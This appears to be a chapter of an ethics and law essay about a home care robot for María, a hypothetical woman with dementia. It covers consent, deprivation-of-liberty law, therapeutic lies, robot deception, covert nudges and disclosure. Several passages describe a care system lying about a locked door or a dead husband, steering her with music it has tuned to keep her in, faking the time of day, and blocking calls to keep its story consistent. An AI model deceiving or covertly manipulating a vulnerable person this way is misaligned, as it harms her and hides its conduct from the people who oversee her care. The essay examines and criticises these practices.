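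It's unclear how much capacity this consent requires. If riskier choices require more, a fairly low level might be enough, since Tamir thinks company and monitoring arguably carry little risk. She seems to have modest robots in mind, because monitoring is hardly low-risk for María once it can lead to a locked door. But a humanoid robot is also designed to seem like a person, and Tamir suggests that someone may need more capacity than usual to see through this and consent freely. She recognises that this requirement could defeat the robot's purpose, because the people it is meant for might fail the test, and those who passed might no longer trust it.

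Changing how people ask for consent could lower the capacity needed to give it. A nurse could show María the robot switched off, with its back panel open, and explain that it is a machine before anyone turned on its face and voice. María might well understand and agree, but if she later came to believe that the robot was a woman called Lucía who had moved in to look after her, she would be living with something she had never agreed to, and somebody would have to ask her again.

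## Consent to constant supervision by people who lack capacity: the law

In her third year with the robot, María asked for a lock on the front door, and in her tenth she cries in front of it. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects physical liberty, largely determines whether the law lets Matthew keep the door shut. It allows states to detain "persons of unsound mind", but only under a procedure laid down in law, and it entitles the detained person to a speedy court decision on whether the detention is lawful. A deprivation of liberty is therefore not always wrong or unlawful, but classifying a confinement as one matters because the person is then entitled to an independent check.

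In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court narrowed the group of people who get this check. The judgment mentions electronic monitoring as one of the measures that carers can overuse or abuse, but it does not concern care machines, so the conclusions below about María's system are inferences from it.

### Three elements and an acid test

In *Storck v Germany* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg held that a deprivation of liberty has three elements:

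1. The person is confined to a particular restricted space for a material period of time (the objective element).
2. She has not validly consented to this confinement (the subjective element).
3. The state is directly or indirectly responsible for it.

The second element causes most of the difficulty when someone lacks capacity. In 1997 Bournewood Hospital admitted an autistic man, known as HL, without using its legal powers to detain patients. He never tried to leave, but the staff were sedating him and would have detained him if he had tried. The House of Lords found this lawful. The Strasbourg court disagreed in 2004, because no legal procedure governed his detention and he had no way to have its merits reviewed. England and Wales then introduced the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, under which independent professionals assess whether someone in a hospital or care home lacks capacity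 and whether detention is in their best interests. If the person lives at home, the Court of Protection has to authorise the detention.

The Supreme Court applied these rules very broadly in *Cheshire West* (2014). One of the three people in the case, MIG, lived with a foster mother whom she called "Mummy" and went to college every day in term time. She was not locked in and had never tried to go out alone, but her foster mother would have stopped her if she had. The judges decided by four votes to three that even this was a deprivation of liberty. Under Lady Hale's "acid test", all that mattered was whether the person was under "continuous supervision and control" and "not free to leave". It made no difference that MIG was content, that her home was a normal one or that her carers meant well, because "a gilded cage is still a cage". Hale preferred to err on the side of caution because people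 as vulnerable as MIG need periodic independent checks on their care. Nobody in the case argued that a person without capacity might still validly consent.

Suppose María now lacks the capacity to decide where she lives and how others look after her. The system watches her day and night and opens the front door only when somebody is there to go out with her. Under the acid test, this would have been confinement however happy she was, unless a court decided that software cannot supervise anyone.

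### The judgment of June 2026

Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to revise a code of practice so that people without capacity could consent to confinement through their wishes and feelings. The Attorney General asked the Supreme Court whether this would be compatible with Article 5. All seven judges held that it would, and they overruled *Cheshire West*. Sales and Simler (2026) held in their judgment, *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, that the acid test from *Cheshire West* had gone beyond anything the Strasbourg court had decided.

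That court looks at a person's concrete situation, including the type, duration, effects and manner of the restrictions, and asks how closely it resembles confinement in a prison cell. No single factor is decisive. In one leading case, Italy had sent a mafioso to live under strict supervision on a tiny island, where he could meet almost nobody. The court found that this deprived him of his liberty, but in other cases it has found that night curfews and special supervision did not.

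Sales and Simler also relied on what had happened since 2014. In the year before *Cheshire West*, care homes and hospitals made 13,700 referrals under the safeguards. In 2023/24 there were 332,455 in England alone, with a backlog of 123,790 cases. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had put the cost of full compliance at £2.2 billion a year. These figures weaken Hale's argument from caution, because the safeguards do not protect people who are never assessed. They do not show that MIG was free, since the scope of a right does not depend on how much it costs to protect.

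The new approach changes the legal significance of almost everything in María's house. Part of the table relies on a summary in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (2026) by Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, three barristers who acted on different sides of the case.

| María's situation | Acid test of 2014 | Judgment of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The system watches her day and night | Half of the test | Relevant, but not enough even together with the lock |
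| She cannot go out alone | The other half | Relevant, though locked care-home doors may be a "fairly limited" restriction |
| She lives in her own home | Irrelevant | Makes a deprivation of liberty less likely if she wants to live there |
| The lock is there to protect her | Irrelevant | Can make it less likely |
| She seems happy | Irrelevant | Usually decisive, if she has a basic understanding of her situation |
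| The system turns away calls and visitors | Not part of the test | Makes it more likely, because it isolates her |
| The system gives her sedatives that keep her quiet | Not part of the test | Makes it more likely |

Restrictions in someone's own home now have to be more severe before they count. The judges give the example of restraint, medication and seclusion combined. María's system already controls the lock, the medicine cabinet and the telephone, so Matthew could impose something close to all three without hiring anyone.

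### Valid consent without capacity

The judges treat valid consent under Article 5 as separate from both capacity and informed consent. A person can give it if she is conscious of her surroundings, has a basic understanding of her living circumstances, can express a view about them in some way, and shows that she accepts them. She doesn't have to weigh alternatives. Silence can be enough if she understands her situation and has had a realistic opportunity to object. Nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt.

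One of the Strasbourg cases behind this resembles María's. HM, an elderly Swiss woman, could no longer look after herself and was suffering from serious neglect. The authorities placed her in a care home, although she objected at first. Once there, she could move about freely and see people. She said she had no reason to be unhappy, and later agreed to stay. The court found that she had not been deprived of her liberty.

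María's request from her third year would probably not count as valid consent in this sense, because the test concerns how she understands and experiences her confinement now. If she cries at the door, her objection will usually mean that she is deprived of her liberty, provided that her circumstances otherwise amount to confinement. Somebody must then get authorisation to keep her in, and the Court of Protection might well decide that staying in is in her best interests. If she seems content, nobody may need to ask the court.

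The check may also disappear later in her illness. The judges hold that a person who is catatonic, for example because of severe dementia, and cannot express any view in words or behaviour has no physical liberty to lose. If María reached that condition, Article 5 would no longer apply to the way the system kept her, even if she had spent the previous year trying to get out.

The third element, state responsibility, is also a problem because Matthew and the company are not the state. According to Sales and Simler, state responsibility is fairly easy to establish in care cases, for instance once officials know that a private party is depriving someone of her liberty. It would probably be enough for a social worker to hear about María's lock. If Matthew bought the system himself and no official knows about it, Article 5 may not protect her. He would still have to meet the *Mental Capacity Act*'s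 conditions for restraint, and María might have a claim for false imprisonment, but somebody would first have to notice and act for her.

### What has changed since June

According to *AGNI* (2026), a note for judges who deal with such applications, *Cheshire West* stopped being good law immediately. The health department published its initial guidance for England on 15 June. *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* explains the changed definition, and the department also advised councils and other bodies on what to do next. England's directors of adult social services issued their own note three days later. Mental Capacity Law and Policy, which collects this material on its page *AGNI resources*, expects much more attention to Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life, and to people's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values.

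Parliament passed a simpler system of authorisation, the Liberty Protection Safeguards, in 2019. When the Supreme Court ruled, the government was reviewing the safeguards and had still not brought them into force.

Northern Ireland's plans are more specific. Anyone relying on a person's consent would have to fill in a form explaining why her wishes and feelings amount to valid consent. There would be a formal review at least once a year and whenever her wishes changed. If her wishes were unclear, the carer would have to seek authorisation as before. This is better than letting carers decide informally that someone is happy, but it leaves the first decision with people who may find it convenient to conclude that she consents. A system that watches María could fill in much of the form, and its record of her moods would then be the main evidence that she needs no outside check.

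### Dignity on both sides

The argument for the judgment is that someone like MIG may not understand a care plan, but she knows whether she feels at home. Sales and Simler consider feeling at home such a basic part of human experience that ignoring her view of it would fail to respect her dignity. Treating her as a detainee also burdens her, because professionals have to visit her repeatedly, and they pass details of her diagnosis, medication and behaviour to strangers. They may then overrule her about whether the place she regards as home is right for her. The Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland had told the judges that a blanket disregard for people's feelings would rarely be in their interests, and it welcomed the ruling.

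The charities Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society took part in the case and argued the opposite. They said that describing MIG as free removes her independent representative and her access to a court while leaving every restriction on her in place. They also said it was incoherent to decide that someone cannot consent to a care arrangement and then accept her consent to that same arrangement. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* (2026) reports that they called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation".

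The charge of incoherence has a reasonable answer, because the judges ask only whether a person is happy in a care arrangement. That does not require her to compare arrangements, as choosing between them would. But this answer is narrower than it seems, because María may know that she likes her kitchen without knowing that a company keeps recordings of her in it. Even if she validly consents to staying indoors, her consent only affects whether Article 5 applies, and does not give anyone permission to record her.

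The charities' evidence about how people express consent is harder to answer. Some people go along with their carers because they fear what will happen otherwise, and others hide their distress or agree with whatever someone suggests. Carers may take a protest for a symptom. Wishes also fluctuate, and it is unclear how much they must change before consent lapses. The judges accept that these difficulties are real and leave them to further guidance and the rule about serious doubt, which protects people only if their carers are willing to doubt their consent.

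Both sides appeal to dignity. Hale thought regular checks recognised disabled people's equal dignity, and her successors think that respecting disabled people's opinions does so too. Hall (2026), in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, therefore asks whether ignoring an opinion that a person expresses without capacity undermines her dignity, or whether giving effect to it does. Wells (2026), in *The Discipline of Reasons*, is more concerned with power, and argues that the Supreme Court arguably permitted a violation of Magna Carta's guarantee that nobody may be detained except by the law of the land. This is close to the republican complaint about the kind master, because a contented person's carers still hold the same power over her but fewer people can make them justify it.

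The judges reply that people in care keep other protections. Carers must act in their best interests, Article 8 still applies, and councils must investigate suspected abuse and are expected to review the care they arrange at least once a year. This reply is fairly good for MIG, whose teachers saw her every day, but poor for María. Her son arranged her care, the agency may have closed her file, and the system can turn visitors away, so she lacks the informal checks that might replace the formal one she has lost.

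### Will and preferences

By contrast, Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity in this sense means having rights and being able to exercise them, for instance by signing a contract or refusing treatment. States must provide the support people need to exercise this capacity. Safeguards must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences", prevent conflicts of interest and undue influence, and include regular review by an independent body.

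The committee that monitors the convention interpreted this strictly in its *General Comment No. 1* (2014). It holds that poor decision-making skills never justify taking away someone's legal capacity, and that states must replace substitute decision-making with support. If a person's wishes remain unknown after significant efforts to find them out, others should act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences rather than her best interests. English law does not go this far, since it allows decision-makers to override a person's wishes. The convention binds the UK internationally but is not part of its domestic law, and the committee's comments are influential but not binding.

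The convention offers supporters of the Supreme Court's judgment some help. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in 2018 that the approach in *Cheshire West* was at odds with the convention's emphasis on the wishes of disabled people. But the Supreme Court gives María's wishes a much smaller role than the UN committee would, using them to help decide whether she gets an Article 5 check but not whether the door opens. The regular independent review that Article 12 requires is also much closer to what Hale wanted than to what María now has.

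The committee's position is attractive when María can say what she wants and needs help to achieve it. Somebody could arrange a companion for an evening walk instead of debating her best interests. The position is less helpful when her wishes conflict. Her written request for a lock might express her will, and her tears might express her preferences, but the phrase "will and preferences" gives no rule for which should prevail. Following her preference to go out on a freezing night could also kill her.

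Article 12 does, however, address undue influence, which the committee says can include deception and manipulation by the person giving support. If a machine gives the support, whoever designs its prompts could exert the same kind of influence.

### Contentment that the machine has arranged

Suppose María stops crying. The system has learned that she gets restless at about six, so it plays choir music in the sitting room and asks her about her old friends. She rarely reaches the hall. When a nurse calls, María says she is happy at home and has everything she needs.

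If she is happy at home but thinks the front door has swollen shut in the damp, she has not accepted being kept in, because she doesn't know that anyone is keeping her in. The required "basic understanding" of her living circumstances should include at least knowing, in however simple a form, that she may not go out alone. The judgment does not address whether she must also know that a machine is watching her.

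The Strasbourg cases show when contentment is good evidence of consent. Mr Mihailovs, a Latvian man without legal capacity, lived in two care homes. He complained about the first and went to court to get out. The Strasbourg court found that he had been deprived of his liberty there. At the second, he could leave for periods of time, said that he was satisfied, and refused to move. The court concluded that he had tacitly agreed to stay. His satisfaction was credible because he had complained and gone to court when he objected to the first home, and because he could compare the two. María has little to compare her situation with, since she has only one house and one system and has forgotten much of what came before.

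HL's case shows the danger of the opposite situation. He never tried to leave the hospital, but it had been sedating him. Sales and Simler say it is clearly relevant if carers medicate someone to keep them compliant. Music is not a sedative. But if the system starts the music because it predicts that María is about to protest, and stops once she has sat down again, it has a similar effect on the evidence, because nobody will find out whether she would have objected. This is so even though a daughter might play music for the same reason.

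A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that María accepts being kept in, and that she would seem content 95% of the time if she did. In an open household, where she could go to the door and complain to visitors, she might seem content only 20% of the time if she did not accept it. Seeing her content on a given day would then raise the probability that she accepts it from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. If the system soothes and diverts her so well that she would seem content 80% of the time even without accepting it, the probability rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. Her calm is therefore weaker evidence of acceptance when the machine is better at calming her. More days of the same behaviour would add little, because the music plays every evening.

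Adapted preferences alone cannot make consent worthless, because then nobody in care could consent to anything. But María's system also controls whether her objections reach other people. It filters her calls and visitors, and it can record her pushing at the door as agitation. She may therefore lack a realistic opportunity to object, and without one her silence does not count as consent.

The rule about serious doubt should apply here. Until someone has tested María's contentment, Matthew and any officials involved should not treat it as valid consent, and if her circumstances otherwise amount to confinement, they should seek authorisation. As a simple test, someone independent could visit on several evenings with the music and prompts switched off, explain that the door is locked and why, and offer to go out with her. If she says she would rather stay in, or goes for a walk and comes home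 willingly, that is some evidence she accepts the arrangement. If she asks on the way back why she can't do this every night, that should be treated as an objection.

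## Deception and hidden influence in a person's own interest

María may believe that the front door has swollen shut because the system told her so. A care machine can mislead or steer someone for her own good in at least four ways:

- It can make a false statement, such as blaming the damp for a locked door.
- It can have an appearance that invites a false belief. A robot cat that purrs when María strokes it may convince her that it is alive, though nobody has told her that it is.
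- It can create a false setting or form part of one. Some care homes paint an exit to look like a bookcase, or put up a bus stop where no bus ever stops, so that residents who want to go home sit down and wait.
- It can nudge her without her noticing, as the choir music does at six o'clock.

Once María learns the truth, a lie about the door no longer works, and neither does the bus stop. But the cat may still comfort her after she finds out what it is, and the music may still keep her in her chair.

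### Comfort that rests on a mistake

In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), Robert Sparrow argued that an imaginary relationship with a robot violates a duty to see the world as it is. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, extend the argument to the care of older people. They argue that happiness is not enough if it rests on a mistake about what robots can offer, a point that also underlies Sparrow's later objection to the windowless nursing home. They think people who feel loved by a robot have usually made such a mistake, whether as a conscious belief or an automatic reaction. Most people want to be loved, not merely to believe that they are, which is why few would swap their lives for a happier one in the perfect simulator imagined by the philosopher Robert Nozick. People also need to know how things are to get what they want. Anyone who deliberately causes the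 mistake treats the person as an object to be managed, even if the aim is to make her happy.

They regard a person's failure to see the world accurately as a minor fault, and deceiving her as a serious wrong. They accept that someone who knows what a robot is may enjoy it, as she might enjoy an interesting view from her window, but they doubt this would do her much lasting good.

María needs to know the facts for practical reasons. If she thinks her husband will be home at seven, she may cook for two and go out at eight to look for him. But the simulator example depends on the person having a real life to return to, where she could find the love she wants. María's husband, Matthew's father, died long before her stroke, and neither the truth nor a lie will bring him back. Sparrow and Sparrow also accept that, other things being equal, it is better for people to be happy than sad. So their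 argument does not settle what to tell her until someone has worked out what harm a comforting lie would do her.

People who respond warmly to a robot may also be less mistaken than this argument assumes. *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) compares the illusions of technology with stage magic, where the audience helps to create the illusion and may know that it is a trick. Some people with dementia want an emotional bond with a robot pet even though they know it is not an animal. The comparison is less helpful if María knows this in the morning but has forgotten it by the evening.

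### Deception that nobody intended

Sorell and Draper take a narrower view of deception in *Second Thoughts about Privacy, Safety and Deception* (2017). They think deception requires someone to create a false belief on purpose, and that a robot deceives people only if its design misleads them into taking it for a real human or animal. PARO can comfort people without anyone trying to make them think it is a real seal, so on this view it does not deceive them. They also hold that deception by robots is wrong only if the deceiver manipulates people for the deceiver's own ends.

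Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, disagree on both points. The viceroy butterfly escapes birds because it looks like the inedible monarch, without intending to deceive them. Care homes give some residents with dementia ordinary baby dolls to stimulate memories and conversation. The dolls' makers meant them for children, but some residents take them for real babies, try to feed them, and give up their own beds so the baby can sleep well.

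Sharkey and Sharkey would judge a deception by its likely effects. A woman who thinks a robot is her friend may neglect other people, worry about the robot, or tell it secrets that it passes on. Her family may visit less because they think she has company. People may also overestimate what a robot understands and let it make decisions it is not fit to make. Those who build and sell the robot share responsibility if they should have foreseen the harm. For sensitive uses such as elder care, Sharkey and Sharkey suggest a default ban until the maker shows convincing evidence of benefit, as drug companies must.

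Under such a broad definition, "deception" no longer implies wrongdoing, and even a slow clock might deceive María. But the definition is useful in practice because the company could not defend a lifelike robot merely by saying it never meant to fool anyone.

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, separates three kinds of robotic deception. A robot may mislead people about the outside world, pretend to have a feeling or ability it lacks, or hide an ability it has. He thinks the pretence is usually not deception, because behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of what another person feels. If a robot behaves consistently and completely like a friend, he argues, people are entitled to treat it as one. He worries much more about a robot that turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording, which he calls a form of betrayal.

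His defence of pretence is weakest in dementia care. He accepts that people can jump to conclusions about a robot, and his remedy is for them to observe more of its behaviour. A visitor would soon notice that the cat never eats, but María may not notice, or may think it is ill.

Danaher judges a robot's lie about the world by the same rules as a human's. A survey reported in PsyPost's *Robots that lie* used his three kinds of deception. Its participants were most approving of a robot that lied to a patient, because the lie spared the patient unnecessary pain, and least approving of a cleaning robot with an undisclosed camera. The survey is evidence of how a kind lie looks to other people, but it didn't include the view of the patient, who might have been less forgiving.

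### What staff in Irish nursing homes thought

In *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues (2023) examined the moral intuitions of people who work with residents. They reanalysed interviews conducted from August to November 2021 with 12 care professionals and 10 managers at eight nursing homes in Ireland. Before each interview, the participants watched a five-minute video about PARO and a much cheaper robot cat. Thirteen had seen a pet robot before, but only seven had used one with residents.

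None of the staff with experience of the robots reported worrying that residents mistook them for real animals, and some thought the belief was good for residents. Staff talked to residents as if the robot cat were alive, asking, for example, whether the kitten was all right in its basket. A woman with very little language left could answer questions about how the cat was, but might not answer any others. Staff also used the robots to encourage residents to get out of bed or take their medicine.

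One care professional disagreed and wanted staff to introduce the cat as a robot as far as possible, because a resident who noticed that it never ate or drank might become distressed. Another participant described a resident who could not walk safely on her own but kept getting up to fetch milk for her robot cat, and became irritated when staff stopped her. Another resident grew so possessive of her robot that staff tried to get more of them. In a few homes, staff had to wean residents off a robot because it was disrupting their daily routines.

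Koh and colleagues conclude that the ethical literature has overemphasized deception and potential harm, since the staff cared more about how residents fared. The milk incident makes this less convincing. The resident risked a fall because she believed something false, so staff who care about her safety also have to care about what she believes.

The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The original interviews were about how to introduce pet robots, so nobody asked participants about deception in depth. Most participants liked the robots, and many people in Ireland keep pets. The researchers interviewed no residents or relatives. The robots also could not talk. A carer who asks after the kitten can tell from the resident's face whether to go on, but María's system would have to judge this for itself.

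### Lies told out of kindness

Carers who lie to people with dementia to spare them distress call this therapeutic lying. Its defenders point out that a woman who cannot retain the news of her husband's death may suffer the shock afresh every evening when she is told, and never get to mourn. They argue that a carer who lies may be responding to what she feels, while one who insists on the facts may mainly be protecting their own conscience. The Mental Health Foundation's inquiry *What Is Truth?* (2016) is more cautious. It describes responses ranging from telling the whole truth, through distraction and going along with the person, to outright lying, and advises carers to start as close to the truth as they can.

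Doctors once used a similar defence for lying to dying patients, and Sharkey and Sharkey note that this is now uncommon. Those patients could have used the truth to settle their affairs and say goodbye. María has little use for the truth about her husband if she forgets it within the hour, so the defence is stronger in her case.

Matthias (2015), in *Robot lies in health care*, argues that robots may sometimes deceive people too, and that doing so can be the morally better choice. He derives four conditions for such deception from an analysis of trust, autonomy and how deception erodes trust. He writes about deception over what the machine can do, such as letting someone think that a robot understands her. A lie about María's husband goes further, but Matthias's concern with trust and autonomy is a good basis for judging it.

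A nurse who tells María that her husband is working late makes one decision about one evening, and can stop if María looks doubtful. Matthew or the company would be giving the system a policy to follow every evening. The system could remember exactly what it had said before, so its lies would be more consistent than those of nurses on changing shifts, who may contradict each other. But María's memory comes and goes. If she had a 5% chance of remembering the funeral each evening, independent of other evenings, the probability that she would catch the system lying at least once in 30 days would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

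Being caught in a lie would do more damage to the system than to a nurse. If María stops trusting one nurse, she can still believe another, but the system that lies about her husband also tells her, in the same voice, which tablets to take and whether the kitchen is on fire. Santa Clara University's *Older adults, carebots and deceit* warns that deception can leave people feeling betrayed and distrustful. María might well refuse her blood thinner because of something the system said about her husband, even if she could no longer remember what it was.

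A lie that has to last for years also depends on other people not contradicting it. An old friend may ring on the anniversary of the death to say that she is thinking of María. Matthew may mention the grave. Since the system filters María's calls and visitors, the easiest way to keep its story consistent would be to block the friend and stop the sitting-room screen from showing photographs of the funeral. No nurse could do this on her own. The lie, though first told out of kindness, would then become a reason to isolate María, possibly without anyone ever having decided to isolate her.

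The defence of therapeutic lies therefore applies to a machine only in rare cases, such as a night when María is frantic, nothing else has calmed her and nobody can come. It does not justify a standing policy of lying. Even in such a case, the machine should report the lie to someone who can take responsibility for it and decide what to do the next evening.

María could consent to the lie in advance, while she has capacity. In her first year with the robot, she could write that she would rather hear that her husband was at work than learn of his death again. Carers would still have to check whether the lie comforted her. Her consent would not cover blocking her friend's calls unless she had considered and agreed to that too.

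### Exits painted as bookcases

Painting a bookcase on a door to keep someone in deceives her just as a false answer would, though it appeals to carers who dislike lying because nobody has to say anything untrue. It also interferes with her more than most lies do, because it hides an option that she has or might ask for. Leaving Barry's clean clothes where he will see them only makes an option easier to find. The bell that signals the end of his class is an intermediate case, because it relies on his false belief that he still teaches but gets him to a real lunch.

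A fake bus stop has more in its favour than an exit door disguised as a bookcase. A resident who sits at the stop shows that she wants to leave, and a carer can sit down beside her and ask where she is going. The bus stop loses this advantage if she is left sitting there alone.

Disguising an exit makes it harder to find out what people want. *Dementia care* (Boddington, 2025) draws on more than 500 days of observation on hospital wards in England and Wales. Staff were likely to see patients with dementia who tried to walk about or leave as "wandering", and so as having no real purpose. In one typical pattern, a patient tries to get up to go to the toilet and a nurse tells her that she is wearing a pad. When she keeps trying, staff raise the bed rails, and when she climbs over them, this seems to confirm that she is irrational. If the exit looked like a bookcase, she might never try to leave,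 and staff would have even less reason to wonder what she wanted.

It would also weaken any claim that she had accepted being kept in, because someone who does not know there is a door has no realistic chance to object.

A home system can create a false setting with the devices it controls. At four in the afternoon, it could close María's blinds, dim the lights and put the clocks forward so that she thought it was bedtime. In a care home, she might see daylight through another window or meet a visitor who had just had lunch. In her own house, the system may control most of the things she would use to check the time.

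### Nudges nobody notices

Borenstein and Arkin ask in *Robotic Nudges* (2016) whether companion robots should nudge their users towards being better people, for example by encouraging behaviour that fits John Rawls's principles of justice. They consider three designs, in which users opt in to the nudges, can opt out of them, or cannot opt out. Care-O-bot's displeased face resembles this kind of nudge. Nudging María to be fairer to others is not paternalistic if done only for their sake, but the three designs also apply to nudges for her own good. Being able to opt out is of little use to María in her tenth year if she does not know that anyone has set the evening music to play.

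Another problem is who, if anyone, chose the music. *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps* (Kühler, 2021) discusses apps that monitor people's health and try to persuade them to improve it. Kühler thinks such an app gains paternalistic potential of its own once it uses AI to analyse people's data and tailor advice with increasing autonomy. He argues that users' trust in it is misplaced because it is opaque. María's system may have tried hundreds of small changes before finding that a hymn at ten to six keeps her away from the door. Perhaps nobody at the company knows that it does this, and María thinks it plays the hymn because she likes it.

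People can reasonably trust doctors whose reasoning they cannot follow, because a doctor has qualifications, answers to a regulator and can explain herself to a colleague. Opacity makes trust misplaced when it leaves people with no such grounds. María's trust in the system would be more reasonable if an outsider regularly checked which changes it had made and how they affected her. The outsider should also ask what Danaher calls the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano writes the love letters that another man signs. María hears the robot's voice, but the hymn may serve the company's wish for fewer alerts.

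One defence of nudges is that they do not depend on secrecy, and some evidence supports this. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015), people filled in a hypothetical advance directive for end-of-life medical treatment, with a default option already selected. The researchers told some of them about the default beforehand and others afterwards, then let them revise their choices. The default still influenced their choices.

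This suggests that designers often don't need to hide a default. But the warning apparently did little to help people resist, which is less reassuring about their freedom. The participants also made a single, hypothetical choice and could presumably remember the warning, whereas María might forget it before the music started. She should hear about the music while she can still refuse it, and somebody else should keep checking it afterwards.

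Carers can also use disclosure as a test by asking what would happen if the person fully understood the influence. If María knew why the hymn was playing, she might laugh and stay in her chair. If she knew that the system had put the clocks forward, she would probably be furious. Some influences pass the test and are still unacceptable, such as threats, which work even when they are open. But when an influence would fail, carers need the same kind of justification as they would for a lie.

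### When María asks for her husband

Around 5:30 each evening, María asks the robot when her husband will be home. The robot could tell her that he is dead. Telling her would respect her right to the facts of her own life, and on some evenings it may be a relief, because she half remembers and wants someone to confirm it. On other evenings the news makes her scream. The robot cannot hold her or cry with her, and Sparrow and Sparrow think that tears are sometimes the only fitting response to another person's suffering. Telling her every evening, however she reacts, would be cruel, and she could do very little with the information.

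If the robot says that he will be home at seven, she may be content for an hour and a half. At seven she will ask again, set the table, or put on her coat and try the door. A vaguer lie, such as that he is working late, would last longer, but the friend who rings on the anniversary could still expose it.

Changing the subject is not always honest, though it seems the kindest answer and is probably what most carers would try. Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, whose account of deception Danaher builds on, say that distracting someone with an irrelevant truth for an ulterior purpose is a kind of deception. They are more tolerant of a friend who avoids judging a bad poem by saying it must have taken a lot of work, because people expect that sort of tact. If the robot answers María by announcing that her favourite programme is on, it relies on her forgetting what she asked. If it did this every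 evening, she would also learn that nobody will talk to her about her husband.

The robot could instead talk about him, perhaps by saying that she seems to be missing him and asking how they met, or by offering to show her their wedding photographs. It doesn't need to correct her if she talks as though he were alive, but it should not say anything that implies he is coming. Her answers may show why she is asking. If she is hungry because he always cooked, she needs dinner, and if she is afraid of the dark house, she needs company, which the robot can only partly provide. If she asks every evening for a month, someone should arrange for a person to be there at half past five.

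Sometimes María will ask outright whether he is dead. By then she has usually guessed the answer, and if the robot dodges the question or denies that he is dead, she is alone with her suspicion. Unless she has instructed otherwise, the robot should gently tell her that he is dead and ring Matthew, who lost him too.

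## What a care machine must disclose, and to whom

When the robot calls Matthew to say that María has been asking about his father, Matthew learns what she asked and how upset she was. María may be glad that he knows, or she may have wanted to keep it to herself. A rule requiring transparency does not settle whether the robot should tell him, because it does not specify what the robot should disclose or to whom.

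"Transparency" also has two nearly opposite meanings. In *Robots and Transparency*, Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019) point out that in computing, a process is transparent if people can use it without being aware of it, whereas in European data protection law, transparency means making a process explicit. By her tenth year with the system, María may hardly notice it. It would be very transparent in the computing sense, but not in the legal sense, which is the one that matters for her consent.

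### Six things to disclose

The table lists six things María might learn from or about her system. The last column gives the earlier positions that offer the clearest reason for each.

| What María learns | What she can do with it | Who has most reason to require it |
|---|---|---|
| That it is a machine | Judge how far to trust it | Ho, since he thinks a robot has no goodwill of its own |
| What it records | Decide what to do and say in front of it | Sorell and Draper, who count privacy among their six values |
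| Who hears about it | Control what others know about her | Sorell and Draper, and republicans, since information gives others power over her |
| What it is about to do | Object, or get out of the way | Sorell and Draper, and Misselhorn, who wants her to be able to override it |
| Why it does it | Correct a mistake | The Andersons, whose numbers people can dispute, and Misselhorn |
| That it has just overridden her | Complain and ask for help | Republicans, since she cannot contest what she does not know about |

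Someone who weighs refusals against harm needs other people to be able to check the numbers, but María need not be one of them. EthEl would reach the same result even if only María's doctor saw its inputs. Misselhorn's avatar depends much more on María, because she has to know what it did before she can correct it. Republicans also want disclosure, but it would not satisfy them, because María could know everything about the lock and still be unable to open the door.

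Tamir wants people to know that a humanoid robot is not human. She also accepts "minimally-necessary deception" if a human-like appearance improves someone's wellbeing without harming their dignity and autonomy too much. These aims conflict, since the robot works partly by making people forget what it is. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which Tamir quotes, called in 2018 for legal limits on leading people to believe that they are dealing with a human being. One compromise would let the robot have a friendly face but never let it deny being a machine. It should also say that it is a machine, without being asked, if someone starts calling it by a human name and asking about its family.

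While piloting the storyboards for *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) found that older people with memory problems tended to react badly to the words "AI" and "agents", but were more open to the same technology when the researchers called it a "bot". A company could exploit this by picking whichever word worries its customers least. María would probably learn more from "I'm a machine, and Matthew put me here" than from any of these three words.

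People may need prompting to ask what a robot records. Felzmann and colleagues note that users tend to relate to robots as if they were alive, so they may not realize that a robot is collecting their data. Tamir proposes offering separate choices about health data, video and audio. María could then accept a fall sensor and refuse a microphone.

A machine that announces what it is about to do gives the person a chance to say no only if it waits for an answer. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, asked people at a Swiss nursing home about a robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk them there. One resident wanted it to knock, come in and briefly explain why it was there. Another said it should not enter without permission, which would require it to wait for an answer after knocking.

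Advance notice also helps people to resist. Tian, Wangmo and Savulescu (2025) interviewed 27 older people and 23 professional carers in Switzerland for *Misalignments of values and preferences*. One carer said that residents who don't want a pressure mat, which alerts staff when they get out of bed, find ways to avoid it, sometimes by climbing out over the foot of the bed. This is probably more dangerous than stepping on the mat, and it defeats the mat's purpose, but it shows staff that the resident objects. Sensors hidden under the floor would detect every exit, but staff would not find out which residents object to them.

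It is especially easy to forget to tell people when the machine has overridden them. In one of Chang and colleagues' storyboards, Felix, who has memory problems and has wandered off before, walks to the front door while his wife, Veronica, is out shopping. The bot locks the door and messages Veronica, and Felix finds that he cannot get out. Nothing in the story suggests that the bot tells him why. Felix is the person most affected, and he could easily conclude that the lock is broken. The bot could say that it has locked the door, that Veronica is on her way home, and that he can speak to her now if he wants to go out. He might be angry, but he would know that the bot had stopped him from leaving.

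### What older people and carers want

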